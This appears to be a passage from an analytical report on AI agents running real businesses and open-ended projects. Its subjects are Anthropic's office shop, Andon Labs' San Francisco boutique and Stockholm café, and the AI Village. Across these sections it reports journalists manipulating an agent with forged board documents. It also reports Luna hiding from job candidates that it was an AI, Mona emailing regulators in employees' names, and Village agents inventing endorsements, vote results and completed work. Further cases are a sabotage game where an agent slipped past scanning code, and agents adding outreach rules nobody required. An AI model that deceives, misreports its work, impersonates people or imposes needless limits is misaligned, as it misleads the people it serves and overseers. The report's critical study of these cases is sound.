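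By late 2025, the novelty had worn off and Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick the agent, so the company handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the setups from both phases. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* dates the installation to mid-November 2025 and the newspaper's article about it to 18 December. Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) retell the newspaper's account in some detail.

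The agent started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve each order, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without asking. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists.

The investigative reporter Katherine Long exchanged about 140 messages with the agent and persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". It announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything in the machine would be free. Another journalist then convinced it that charging for goods violated the newspaper's policy, so the prices stayed at zero. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live betta fish. All of these arrived, and the newsroom gave them away. A PlayStation costs far more than the $80 limit, so a person probably approved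 that purchase, unless someone had lifted the limit by then.

The CEO agent ended the free promotion and said it would wait for sales to resume. Long responded with forged documents in which the company's board suspended the CEO agent's authority and all for-profit sales. The CEO agent resisted for a while, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again.

The supervisor undid the damage once, but the fix lasted only until a customer supplied a forged order from someone higher up. Neither agent seems to have had a reliable way to check whether a board had really met. Wilkins describes both agents as present from the start, whereas Anthropic says the reporters tested the shop with and without a CEO agent, so it is hard to say how much worse the shop did without one.

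The experiment ended after about three weeks. Both retellings put the agent about $1,000 or more in the red, but the newspaper's own headline gives the figure as hundreds of dollars. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for risks, called the result "enormous progress".

### Reports from 2026

In 2026 the founders of Andon Labs described the project's current state in interviews, the most detailed of which was with Latent Space. By then the agents in Anthropic's office were running on a newer Sonnet model, and Claudius was less likely to quote prices that were too low. The two agents had also divided the work more sensibly. The CEO agent handled new projects, such as a mystery box for customers, and Claudius handled everyday requests.

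The agents still got in each other's way. Once, the CEO agent told Claudius not to buy an item because it would buy it itself. Claudius was already checking out and hadn't read the message, so it completed the order. The CEO agent then complained that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and said they would need to talk about Claudius's job.

Petersson makes a stronger claim in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He says the shop was doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and he doubts humans could do much better now. Petersson sells tests of this kind and gave no figures, so his claim needs better evidence.

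The same article describes a test that supports him in part. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters had Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, buy supplies for the attendees. It refused to order firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made (a problem also seen in phase one), and ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Rejecting one forged letter is easier than holding out for 140 messages, so the test doesn't show that the weakness seen in the newsroom is gone.

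Anthropic has also moved on to Project Deal, which PYMNTS describes as an internal marketplace where agents buy and sell on behalf of people.

### Why the agent gave so much away

Anthropic's preferred explanation is that training its models to be helpful makes them poor shopkeepers, much as training made the agents in Smallville overly cooperative. It only "speculated" about this in the first report and "suspected" it in the second.

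The explanation fits the discounts, the free cubes and the CEO agent's many exceptions. It also fits what Andon Labs saw in agents running on OpenAI's models. One, on GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and repeated the claim when Backlund questioned it. Another, on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team and then made up names for its four members because a customer had asked for them. Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found consisted of agents making things up to please customers.

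Some of the agent's mistakes look more like poor business judgement, or a failure to act on a good opportunity, than a result of helpfulness. An agent trying only to please customers would have sold the Irn-Bru to the customer who asked for it at $100, and leaving the price of Coke Zero unchanged helped nobody.

Missing tools explain another group of mistakes. In phase one the agent could not easily see what it had paid for an item, and it had only its own notes to keep track of customers. Once it had better tools and had to check prices, its quotes to honest customers improved a lot, though the newer models probably helped too. But the onion contract, the false election and the free-for-all in the newsroom all happened after at least some of these improvements. Knowing what an item cost didn't help when the agent had accepted a false reason to charge nothing. Some of the later failures suggest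 that it also needed a way to confirm who was speaking and whether a document was real.

The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs says that people at most of its sites tried to trick the agents several times a day, and concedes that this made the experiments somewhat less realistic. Few ordinary customers would send a snack machine 140 messages, and they would have caused smaller losses. Some of the improvement in phase two came from Anthropic's employees losing interest. But the number of attempts affects only how often an agent fails, and one persistent customer could find the same weakness in a shop open to the public.

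The evidence supports Anthropic's explanation that training in helpfulness led to the giveaways, while poor tools account for many of the pricing errors. Neither the training nor the tools explain the identity episode. Nobody has tested Anthropic's explanation directly by running the same shop with a model that lacked that training. Petersson says that newer models behave less like assistants, but that may bring other problems. According to Latent Space, Claude models have lied, avoided paying refunds and formed price cartels in Andon Labs' simulated competitions.

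## Andon Market and Andon Café: agents that hire staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses run by agents whose work included hiring staff. Luna ran a boutique in San Francisco, and Mona ran a café in Stockholm. Both agents recruited people, set their shifts and evaluated their work. The agent in Anthropic's office had once offered a customer a security job, but it had no authority to do so. Both new businesses were open to the public, whereas the office shops had served mostly employees and reporters.

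### What Luna decided

Luna, which initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a corporate card and a budget of up to $100,000 to make a profit in the shop Andon Labs had leased. It chose the shop's concept, set the prices, bought the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist to paint the logo, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

Andon Market became a boutique selling books, candles, art prints, games and artisan food. Luna's slogan on the shop's website is "The most human kind of store, for the most intentional kind of life." Stan notes that the stock includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that outthink people, and can't tell whether Luna meant this as a joke. In an early post about running the shop, Luna listed some of the decisions it made in one week: orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell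 local art on commission, and changes to the staff schedule.

Luna follows events in the shop through email, a phone line and still images from a security camera, while people do the in-person work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants were greeting customers and restocking the shelves when its reporter visited. Setting up the shop also took more human help than Luna planned for. NBC News reported that Luna bought internet service from AT&T and booked an early-morning installation without checking that anyone could be there. It then asked Leah Stamm, its main contact at Andon Labs, to come in at 8 a.m. the next day.

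### Hiring and scheduling

Luna posted the job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs' launch post, as summarised in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, says Luna chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Most of the deception in the office shops involved agents making things up to please a customer, whereas Luna withheld a fact that candidates would have wanted to know because disclosing it could make hiring harder.

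Luna also made false statements to journalists, who could check them against the shop. A job candidate on the phone had nothing to check Luna's answers against and no particular reason to ask.

Disclosing that an AI was doing the hiring doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle. Mona's LinkedIn advertisement in Stockholm opened with this disclosure, and about 30 people applied, some with doctorates. The comparison with Luna is loose because the labour markets, the models and possibly the instructions differed, but Luna's assumption that disclosure would put candidates off looks untested at best.

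SFist reported that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. Claw Times, drawing on Business Insider, placed the failure on the day after the grand opening and added that Luna emailed employees to ask whether someone could come in. "This is the day it really should be on its toes," Lukas Petersson said.

Luna sometimes acted quickly on what it had just seen. When a camera image showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it added a stricter phone rule to the employee handbook. Petersson said this felt dystopian. Luna handled the handbook's lateness rule very differently.

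### The dismissal

Andon Labs made the dismissal public in mid-August 2026. The most detailed account comes from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna wrote these rules six days before it hired the employee.

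The employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Stan reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it never took the further step that its own policy allowed. Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

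Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but still proposed only another warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes as formal. A researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal talks and a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

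*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the firing entirely to the agent in its headline. Andon Labs calls it the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human, but admits that it had to remind Luna to act. It would be more accurate to say that Luna recommended dismissal after two human prompts. The first prompt was fairly leading, since a manager who hears the owner wonder whether someone is the right fit can guess what the owner has in mind. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs has said that its staff intervene only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating a late employee is neither, so the company went beyond its own rule.

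Sources also disagree about which model made the recommendation. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. Andon Labs probably changed the model after April. If so, the model that lost track of the handbook may not have written it, and the new model would have known about the handbook only through whatever notes the scaffold passed on.

Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the company concluded that more capable models would reach Luna's verdict while weaker ones would hesitate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended dismissal. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in 20% of runs. Three runs per model is very few, because a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight. The low figure for GPT-4o does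 fit its reputation for agreeing with people too readily.

A model that recommends dismissal when asked would also not necessarily have raised the matter itself. Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and he rejected the idea that the case showed AI being harsher on workers. He is more worried about later models, which he says developers increasingly train to pursue goals ruthlessly.

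### A replacement without references

Luna then had to fill the vacancy, and it was even more lenient with the applicant than it had been with the employee. Several things about this person were concerning, including frequent job changes, which Luna read as broad experience. Andon Labs replayed this decision 21 times across different models, and the models recommended hiring every time.

The company then reminded the models of what had gone wrong with the previous employee. In 18 of the 21 runs, they now wanted to check references first. In the real shop, Luna could not reach any of the people the applicant had listed, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them. The models made the same recommendation in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check.

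This is better evidence of a general weakness than the dismissal is, because the models agreed closely with each other. When prompted, they said that employers check references, but most of them treated a failed check as a formality they had completed.

### Mona's café

Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, according to Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs found the premises and signed the lease.

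Mona did well at the paperwork. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also wrote the menu, as AFP reported in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune. Mona also hired sensibly, choosing Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, over applicants with doctorates and technology jobs.

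Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a few staff. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. Bread was a daily problem. Mona ordered too much on some days and missed the order on others, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu.

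Hanna Petersson blamed the context window. Once an old order drops out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". That would explain duplicate purchases, like the hypothetical fridge agent's cola, but not the eggs or the tomatoes. Mona bought the tomatoes because the fresh ones were spoiling too fast. In both cases, Mona lacked knowledge of the kitchen and the food, which it could have got by asking a barista before placing the order.

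Mona also sent emails to city regulators in employees' names. This is more serious than a bad order, because staff can return or store unwanted napkins, but an official who receives such an email will assume the employee wrote it. The employee may then have to answer for a statement they never made, and neither they nor the official had agreed to this. The agent's skill at getting through bureaucracy gave it the opportunity to send these emails.

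Mona also granted discounts to people who sent it a single email, whereas the reporters in the Wall Street Journal newsroom had to spend much longer persuading their shop's agent. Mona's instruction to be friendly and easygoing probably contributed.

### From Gemini to GPT-5.5

By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit to the café after the change. Grzelczak thought the company wanted to compare how the two models ran a business.

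Grzelczak had noticed a clear difference. The earlier Mona was relaxed, replied in its own time and didn't push. The new one checked the stock down to the number of boxes, and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. The stock checks were a real improvement, since the agent had previously bought thousands of gloves. The visiting columnist called the new Mona a busybody, a word Grzelczak did not use.

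The new fault was roughly the opposite of the old one. On the day of the visit, most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any. Mona had questioned staff about unsold buns and then failed to buy more, which suggests closer supervision of people but no improvement in running the café. The model may not be the only cause, since Mona had also missed bread orders while running on Gemini, and by June there was hardly any money left to buy stock.

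Mona did listen to the staff on small matters. When Grzelczak asked for a refrigerator for sandwiches, Mona looked at the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. After he explained that ready-made sandwiches went bad before they sold, it agreed to stop having them made in advance.

All of this is based on one barista's impressions and one visit. Andon Labs changed the model while the café was running, so the season, the budget and the staff's experience also changed. Separating the model's effect from other factors would require two similar cafés or several switches back and forth between models.

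### Sales and spending

The café attracted opposite headlines in the same week of May. Landymore's headline described the agent as "inexorably" driving the shop out of business, while PYMNTS ran *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By then, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to an Associated Press story carried by AJC (2026). Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, but the AP reported that much of it went to one-time setup costs. The AP's explanation is more plausible, since supplies such as napkins and gloves are cheap.

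Later figures are worse, and setup costs don't fully explain them. Over two months, the café paid suppliers about $15,000 and made about $9,000 in sales, a gap of about $6,000 before rent, wages or model fees. If those were its first two months, well over half of the sales came in the first four weeks, which suggests that many early customers came once out of curiosity.

On the day of the June visit, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) remaining from 300,000 (about $28,000). The AP had reported a lower starting sum, perhaps because Andon Labs had since added money or counted differently. The balance fell by another 715 kronor before lunch. Even if the café lost only that much each day, the money would have run out in under four weeks. The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably funded it for some of the time since.

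Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, before counting the cost of the coffee, the premises and the barista.

The boutique started with more money than the café and has lost a smaller share of it. Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In August, the balance was $61,186, down from $100,000 in March, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which draws on TIME's reporting. The drop of almost $39,000 already accounts for income from sales, and some of it must have gone toward fitting out the shop. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers,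 according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These two shops are not enough to judge whether AI-run businesses could ever be profitable, because both would be hard to make profitable even with a human manager.

### Forgetting, verification and initiative

Luna and Mona both forgot things, but they would need different fixes. Luna's handbook still existed, and Luna found it as soon as someone told it to look. A scaffold that showed Luna the attendance rules whenever an employee reported being late would probably have been enough, just as required price checks helped the office shop. Some of Mona's lapses came more from failing to keep track of a changing situation. It booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. It gave up a chess game against Grzelczak after a few moves because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. Searching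 old notes would help less with these lapses, because a café needs an up-to-date record of stock, bookings and shifts.

Neither agent reliably checked whether a plan would work for the people who had to carry it out. Mona scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Luna made the same kind of mistake with the internet installation, but in that case Stamm could be asked to come in. Human managers make such mistakes too, but they usually know from experience that someone has to be there to open a locked door.

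The agents differed most from a competent human manager in initiative. Both were energetic when setting up something new, such as a brand or a permit application, but passive when they had to refuse someone or return to an old problem. In an earlier post, Andon Labs reported that Luna and Mona had together approved all 26 leave requests and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. LobsterBlog attributes all 27 cases to Luna. The lack of warnings also seems inconsistent with the warnings in the dismissal case, unless the count covers an earlier period. Luna once approved shifts on seven consecutive days, which may have broken California labour law.

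This kind of leniency helps an employee who wants a day off, but colleagues have to cover the shift. Despite this leniency, workers at the boutique described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), citing TIME's article, reports that one of them said he was there because he needed a job. Mona's questions about the cinnamon buns are the main sign that a different model can make an agent less passive, although Mona had forgotten to order the buns.

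## The AI Village: agents pursuing open-ended public goals

Unlike Luna and Mona, which each had one business to run, the agents in the AI Village move from one goal to the next, and most of the goals have nothing to do with profit. AI Digest, a charity project that explains what current AI can do, runs the Village. The first four agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested the idea, though his version had 100 agents, each with its own goal.

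Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all talk in a shared chat. The organisers usually add a new model when a leading company releases one, and they rarely remove an agent. Two exceptions were Grok 4, which could not use the tools, and o3, which had spread false information for months. By late August 2026 the Village had 27 agents, each running a different model, according to the project's post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026).

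The project's own posts give different dates for when viewers stopped being able to write in the chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* gives August 2025, but Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says the organisers closed the chat midway through a merchandise contest that ended in mid-July. On either date, the first two goals below took place with the chat open and the fourth with it closed. Outsiders could still influence the agents after that, because the agents could read emails and comments. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outsider's account of a blogging week in November 2025, describes Claude Opus 4.5 keeping a line in its memory notes, apparently because a stranger had commented that the line would be important soon.

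### A fundraiser and an event in a park

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Over about five weeks in April and May 2025, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet the clear top performer in *Season 1 Recap*. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The others contributed much less. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no clear reason, and Reddit suspended o1's account for being a bot.

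The agents spent much of their time on planning documents and donation trackers, some of which duplicated each other, until the organisers urged them to do something else. Visitors in the chat both helped and distracted them. When Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors, it made up the address and then treated the failed delivery as a technical fault until a person explained that the address wasn't real. Other visitors asked the agents for computer games and maths tutoring in Spanish. A year later, Tekofsky (2026) acknowledged in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the people watching were also the main source of donations.

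The agents chose the next goal themselves, taking part of it from a suggestion on Twitter. The goal was to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the sign-up form, and promoted the event. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, heard the story and voted on what should happen at each branch.

The agents had made little progress on finding a venue. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* counts eight emails to venues in 26 days, only one of them from o3, which was in charge of the search. One venue wanted $7,500, but the agents had no money; o3 had made up their budget and had also claimed to have a phone. The organisers eventually told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park.

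o3 told Sonnet to look up a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them there had never been one. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) includes an organiser's message telling the agents that one of them had probably made the list up and all of them had then saved it to memory.

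Humans did much of the work that made the event possible. Visitors taught the agents to paste links, because the agents kept typing web addresses from memory and getting them wrong. The organisers provided someone to livestream the event. Larissa Schiavo, who had answered a tweet from Sonnet, hosted it and read out the slides.

### Merchandise and a study without its experiment

In the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June, each agent opened its own online shop and tried to make the most profit. Claude Opus 4 won with $126, and the Village made about $200 in total. Viewers were often the customers, and before the chat closed, some also fed the agents false stories about surging "squirrel stocks". After the contest, the agents discovered that their T-shirts came in only one size because they had misunderstood the supplier's website.

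Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. It kept missing buttons with the mouse and recorded each miss in its memory as a software bug, which made later misses look like more bugs. It published a "plea for help" from a "trapped AI". The organisers fixed its computer and talked with it until its messages became less despairing.

The goal for September 2025 was to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the design had 18 conditions, and Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that it needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition. But Opus 4.1 never built the step that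 assigned people to conditions, and it noticed only when it exported the data, which contained 39 responses and no groups to compare. Even if participants had been assigned, each condition would have had only about two people.

The agents spent the first four days planning, until an organiser told them to start. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that the organisers then stepped in because the agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they had. The organisers also paid for a better survey account, since the free one stopped at ten responses, and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers. CAPTCHAs and suspended accounts blocked most other ways of recruiting. Emails to more than 25 professors brought in almost no participants.

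Two agents, Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did nearly all the work. GPT-5 mostly helped o3 keep a list of software bugs, most of which were the agents' own mistakes.

### What the agents told outsiders

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, the Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

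The agents emailed charities as part of a goal to reduce global poverty. They had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they wanted charities to use it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what happened after Heifer International declined in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". In later emails, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 had received one of the two rejections itself, and its notes recorded both the rejection and the "social proof", but it used only the "social proof".

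The agents copied the first error from each other, but copying doesn't explain why the claim kept growing. The agents' emails to games journalists about a daily puzzle they had made didn't start with such an error. Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first, but after five to ten they began adding false claims about teachers using the game in class, testimonials and user numbers. Perhaps each email served as a model for the next, so small exaggerations added up, but nobody has tested this.

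Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful, and Tekofsky tentatively calls it the most honest agent in the Village up to then. But it sent only seven emails, and the Claude agents were often still accurate after that many. GPT-5 also sent seven, and its emails included made-up endorsements. The comparison between companies would be more convincing if the agents had sent similar numbers of emails.

The agents also misled each other and the organisers. When viewers asked o3 for the results of a vote on whether it should stay in charge of the event, it made up a result in its favour. Sonnet checked and found that 9 of 13 votes had gone against o3. o3 also had a habit of writing placeholder data into its notes and later treating the data as real. Opus 4 reported completing more than 50 tests in a benchmark it had helped design, but had done only a fraction of them.

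False reports like these can end up in the project's own record. During a week of computer games, Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong, but Tekofsky found that it had never matched a pair. AI Digest's timeline still lists Opus 4.1 as having finished the game. A Claude model writes the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about accuracy, and this one seems to be based on the agent's own claim.

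The project then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that didn't exist. This is a minimum, because it excludes cases in which the agent didn't write down its intention. The only reason recorded for the invented user numbers was that such figures would demonstrate relevance.

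### How late-2025 models compared with early ones

Tekofsky's review of 2025 concludes that the newer models were much better at long, open-ended goals. GPT-5.2 had not abandoned goals for spreadsheets or made up a phone, as o3 had. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 8 games and made 8 exhibits. Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in one week.

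The improvement in reliability is plausible, but the numbers measure output more than quality. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so comparing it with a Sonnet can't separate the effect of the model's age from that of its size. The Village also has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so nobody can tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro generally blames software or whether this copy did so because it had filled its notes with imaginary bugs.

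The evidence for greater honesty is weaker. According to the review, late-2025 agents tend to be more truthful, but some of the wildest claims about Heifer came from Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had joined only in late September and October. Newer models also found shortcuts. When asked to empty an inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves, which the Claude agents refused to do.

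### Can agents fool each other?

In March 2026 the organisers tested deception directly, as Tekofsky describes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* Twelve agents built a role-playing video game together. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and anyone who rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day, which would average two saboteurs a day with a six-sided die. A saboteur had to get a recognisable reference to an egg into the video game without the others noticing. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next morning.

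Two saboteurs succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each on its second attempt. The other agents had written programs to scan new code for a list of egg-related words, and they added any new word that got through. Opus 4.6 got past the scanners by drawing a shape. The group caught the four other saboteurs, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had at first refused the role because it would be voted out if caught and could no longer work on the game.

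The group was also bad at recognising innocent agents. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found a hidden "EGG" pattern in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but the vote against it was unanimous, and it apologised.

Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine update that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 presented the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. By the end of the day, the agent that had first noticed the confession was apologising for spreading unverified information.

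The game's rules required the saboteurs to deceive, so the results are some evidence of skill but little evidence of how often agents would deceive unprompted. The dice also gave the agents unequal chances. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models, never rolled a 1.

### Why a second fundraiser raised less

For the Village's first anniversary, in April 2026, the organisers repeated the original charity goal with newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the first total, from seventeen people who gave an average of $30 each. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary of the campaign's later days, reports that the agents produced a 29-page website, two videos, two games and a poem that donors could unlock at $500.

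The models were far from the only thing that had changed:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with o1, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and others | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | Allowed | Banned at first, later allowed with approval |
| Where they promoted it | Twitter, forums, the press | Mostly sites for AI agents |
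| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | Agents already common at work |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Total to beat | None | $232, until an organiser corrected it |

The last row refers to a mistake. The agents had found $232 listed on one of the old donation pages and took it for the whole 2025 total. They had reached $300 and were celebrating when an organiser told them the real total was $1,984.

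The ban on contacting strangers probably mattered more. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro quotes the organiser's directive against unsolicited outreach and says it forced a major change of strategy. The rule might have ruled out Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 press release and forum post. When the organisers introduced a tool for requesting approval, a bug lost the first day's requests.

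The agents also used their freedom poorly. They had spent the previous week talking to other AI agents online, and they continued to do so. On one blogging platform for agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds. Kozobarich thinks the agents put too much effort into proving that the campaign was genuine and too little into reaching people who might give.

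Tekofsky mainly blames the smaller human audience, and says the result obviously doesn't make the 2025 models better fundraisers. That seems right, because almost everything else in the table should have lowered the total. The newer models may have been much better at fundraising and still raised less, or they may have been no better. We can't tell which from one total per year. Running the 2025 models in April 2026 under the same rules would have helped, although that campaign would also have lacked the novelty of the first.

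The comparison does support the narrower claim that websites, videos and games did not bring in donors by themselves when few people were watching. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until one supporter, known as Minuteandone, told it that it could. The same supporter reported broken links and a misleading thank-you page. In 2025 the agents had a chat full of people who helped in this way, as well as some who were less helpful.

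### Goals since June 2026

In June 2026 the organisers also repeated the event goal. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) reports that more than 70 people signed up and 15 came, fewer than in 2025. The venue search took an afternoon instead of weeks, mainly because Larissa Schiavo, now assigned to help, offered the agents two options and signed the rental agreement. The organisers paid for the venue. The agents' own work had improved too. Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street address before it went on the flyers, and Claude Fable 5 went through the materials as a shy guest would and found several dead ends.

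The agents had trouble with a live audience. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was rewriting its memory notes, and Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice. When a guest held up a coat hanger to the camera, three agents confidently misidentified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or strap, and a blank white rectangle.

The following week's goal was to reduce global suffering. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), the most capable agents, which have their own chat room, built a first-aid website covering 14 topics. Agents in the other room raised an "impressiveness" score by running millions of simple calculations until an organiser stopped them. In an early September snapshot of AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the goal itself was to maximise a score, the number of followers on a site called delve.town.

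The project's August post compares the Village with an incident at OpenAI in which agents coordinated in unexpected ways. The post says it selected observations that fit the comparison, but its findings about individual models are still useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the bossiest model and had the highest detected rate of duping other agents. GPT-5.5 had cheated at Wordle, while the organisers had not caught a Claude agent cheating. The GPT-5.6 agents had started setting themselves stricter rules against contacting people than the organisers' prompts required. One filled its memory with such rules while its goal was outreach to other AI agents. In 2025, by contrast, agents had sent too many emails.

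### What the group added and what it spoiled

The organisers have run a few Village goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky says that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. There are no published figures, but if this is right, the extra agents hindered the work almost as much as they helped.

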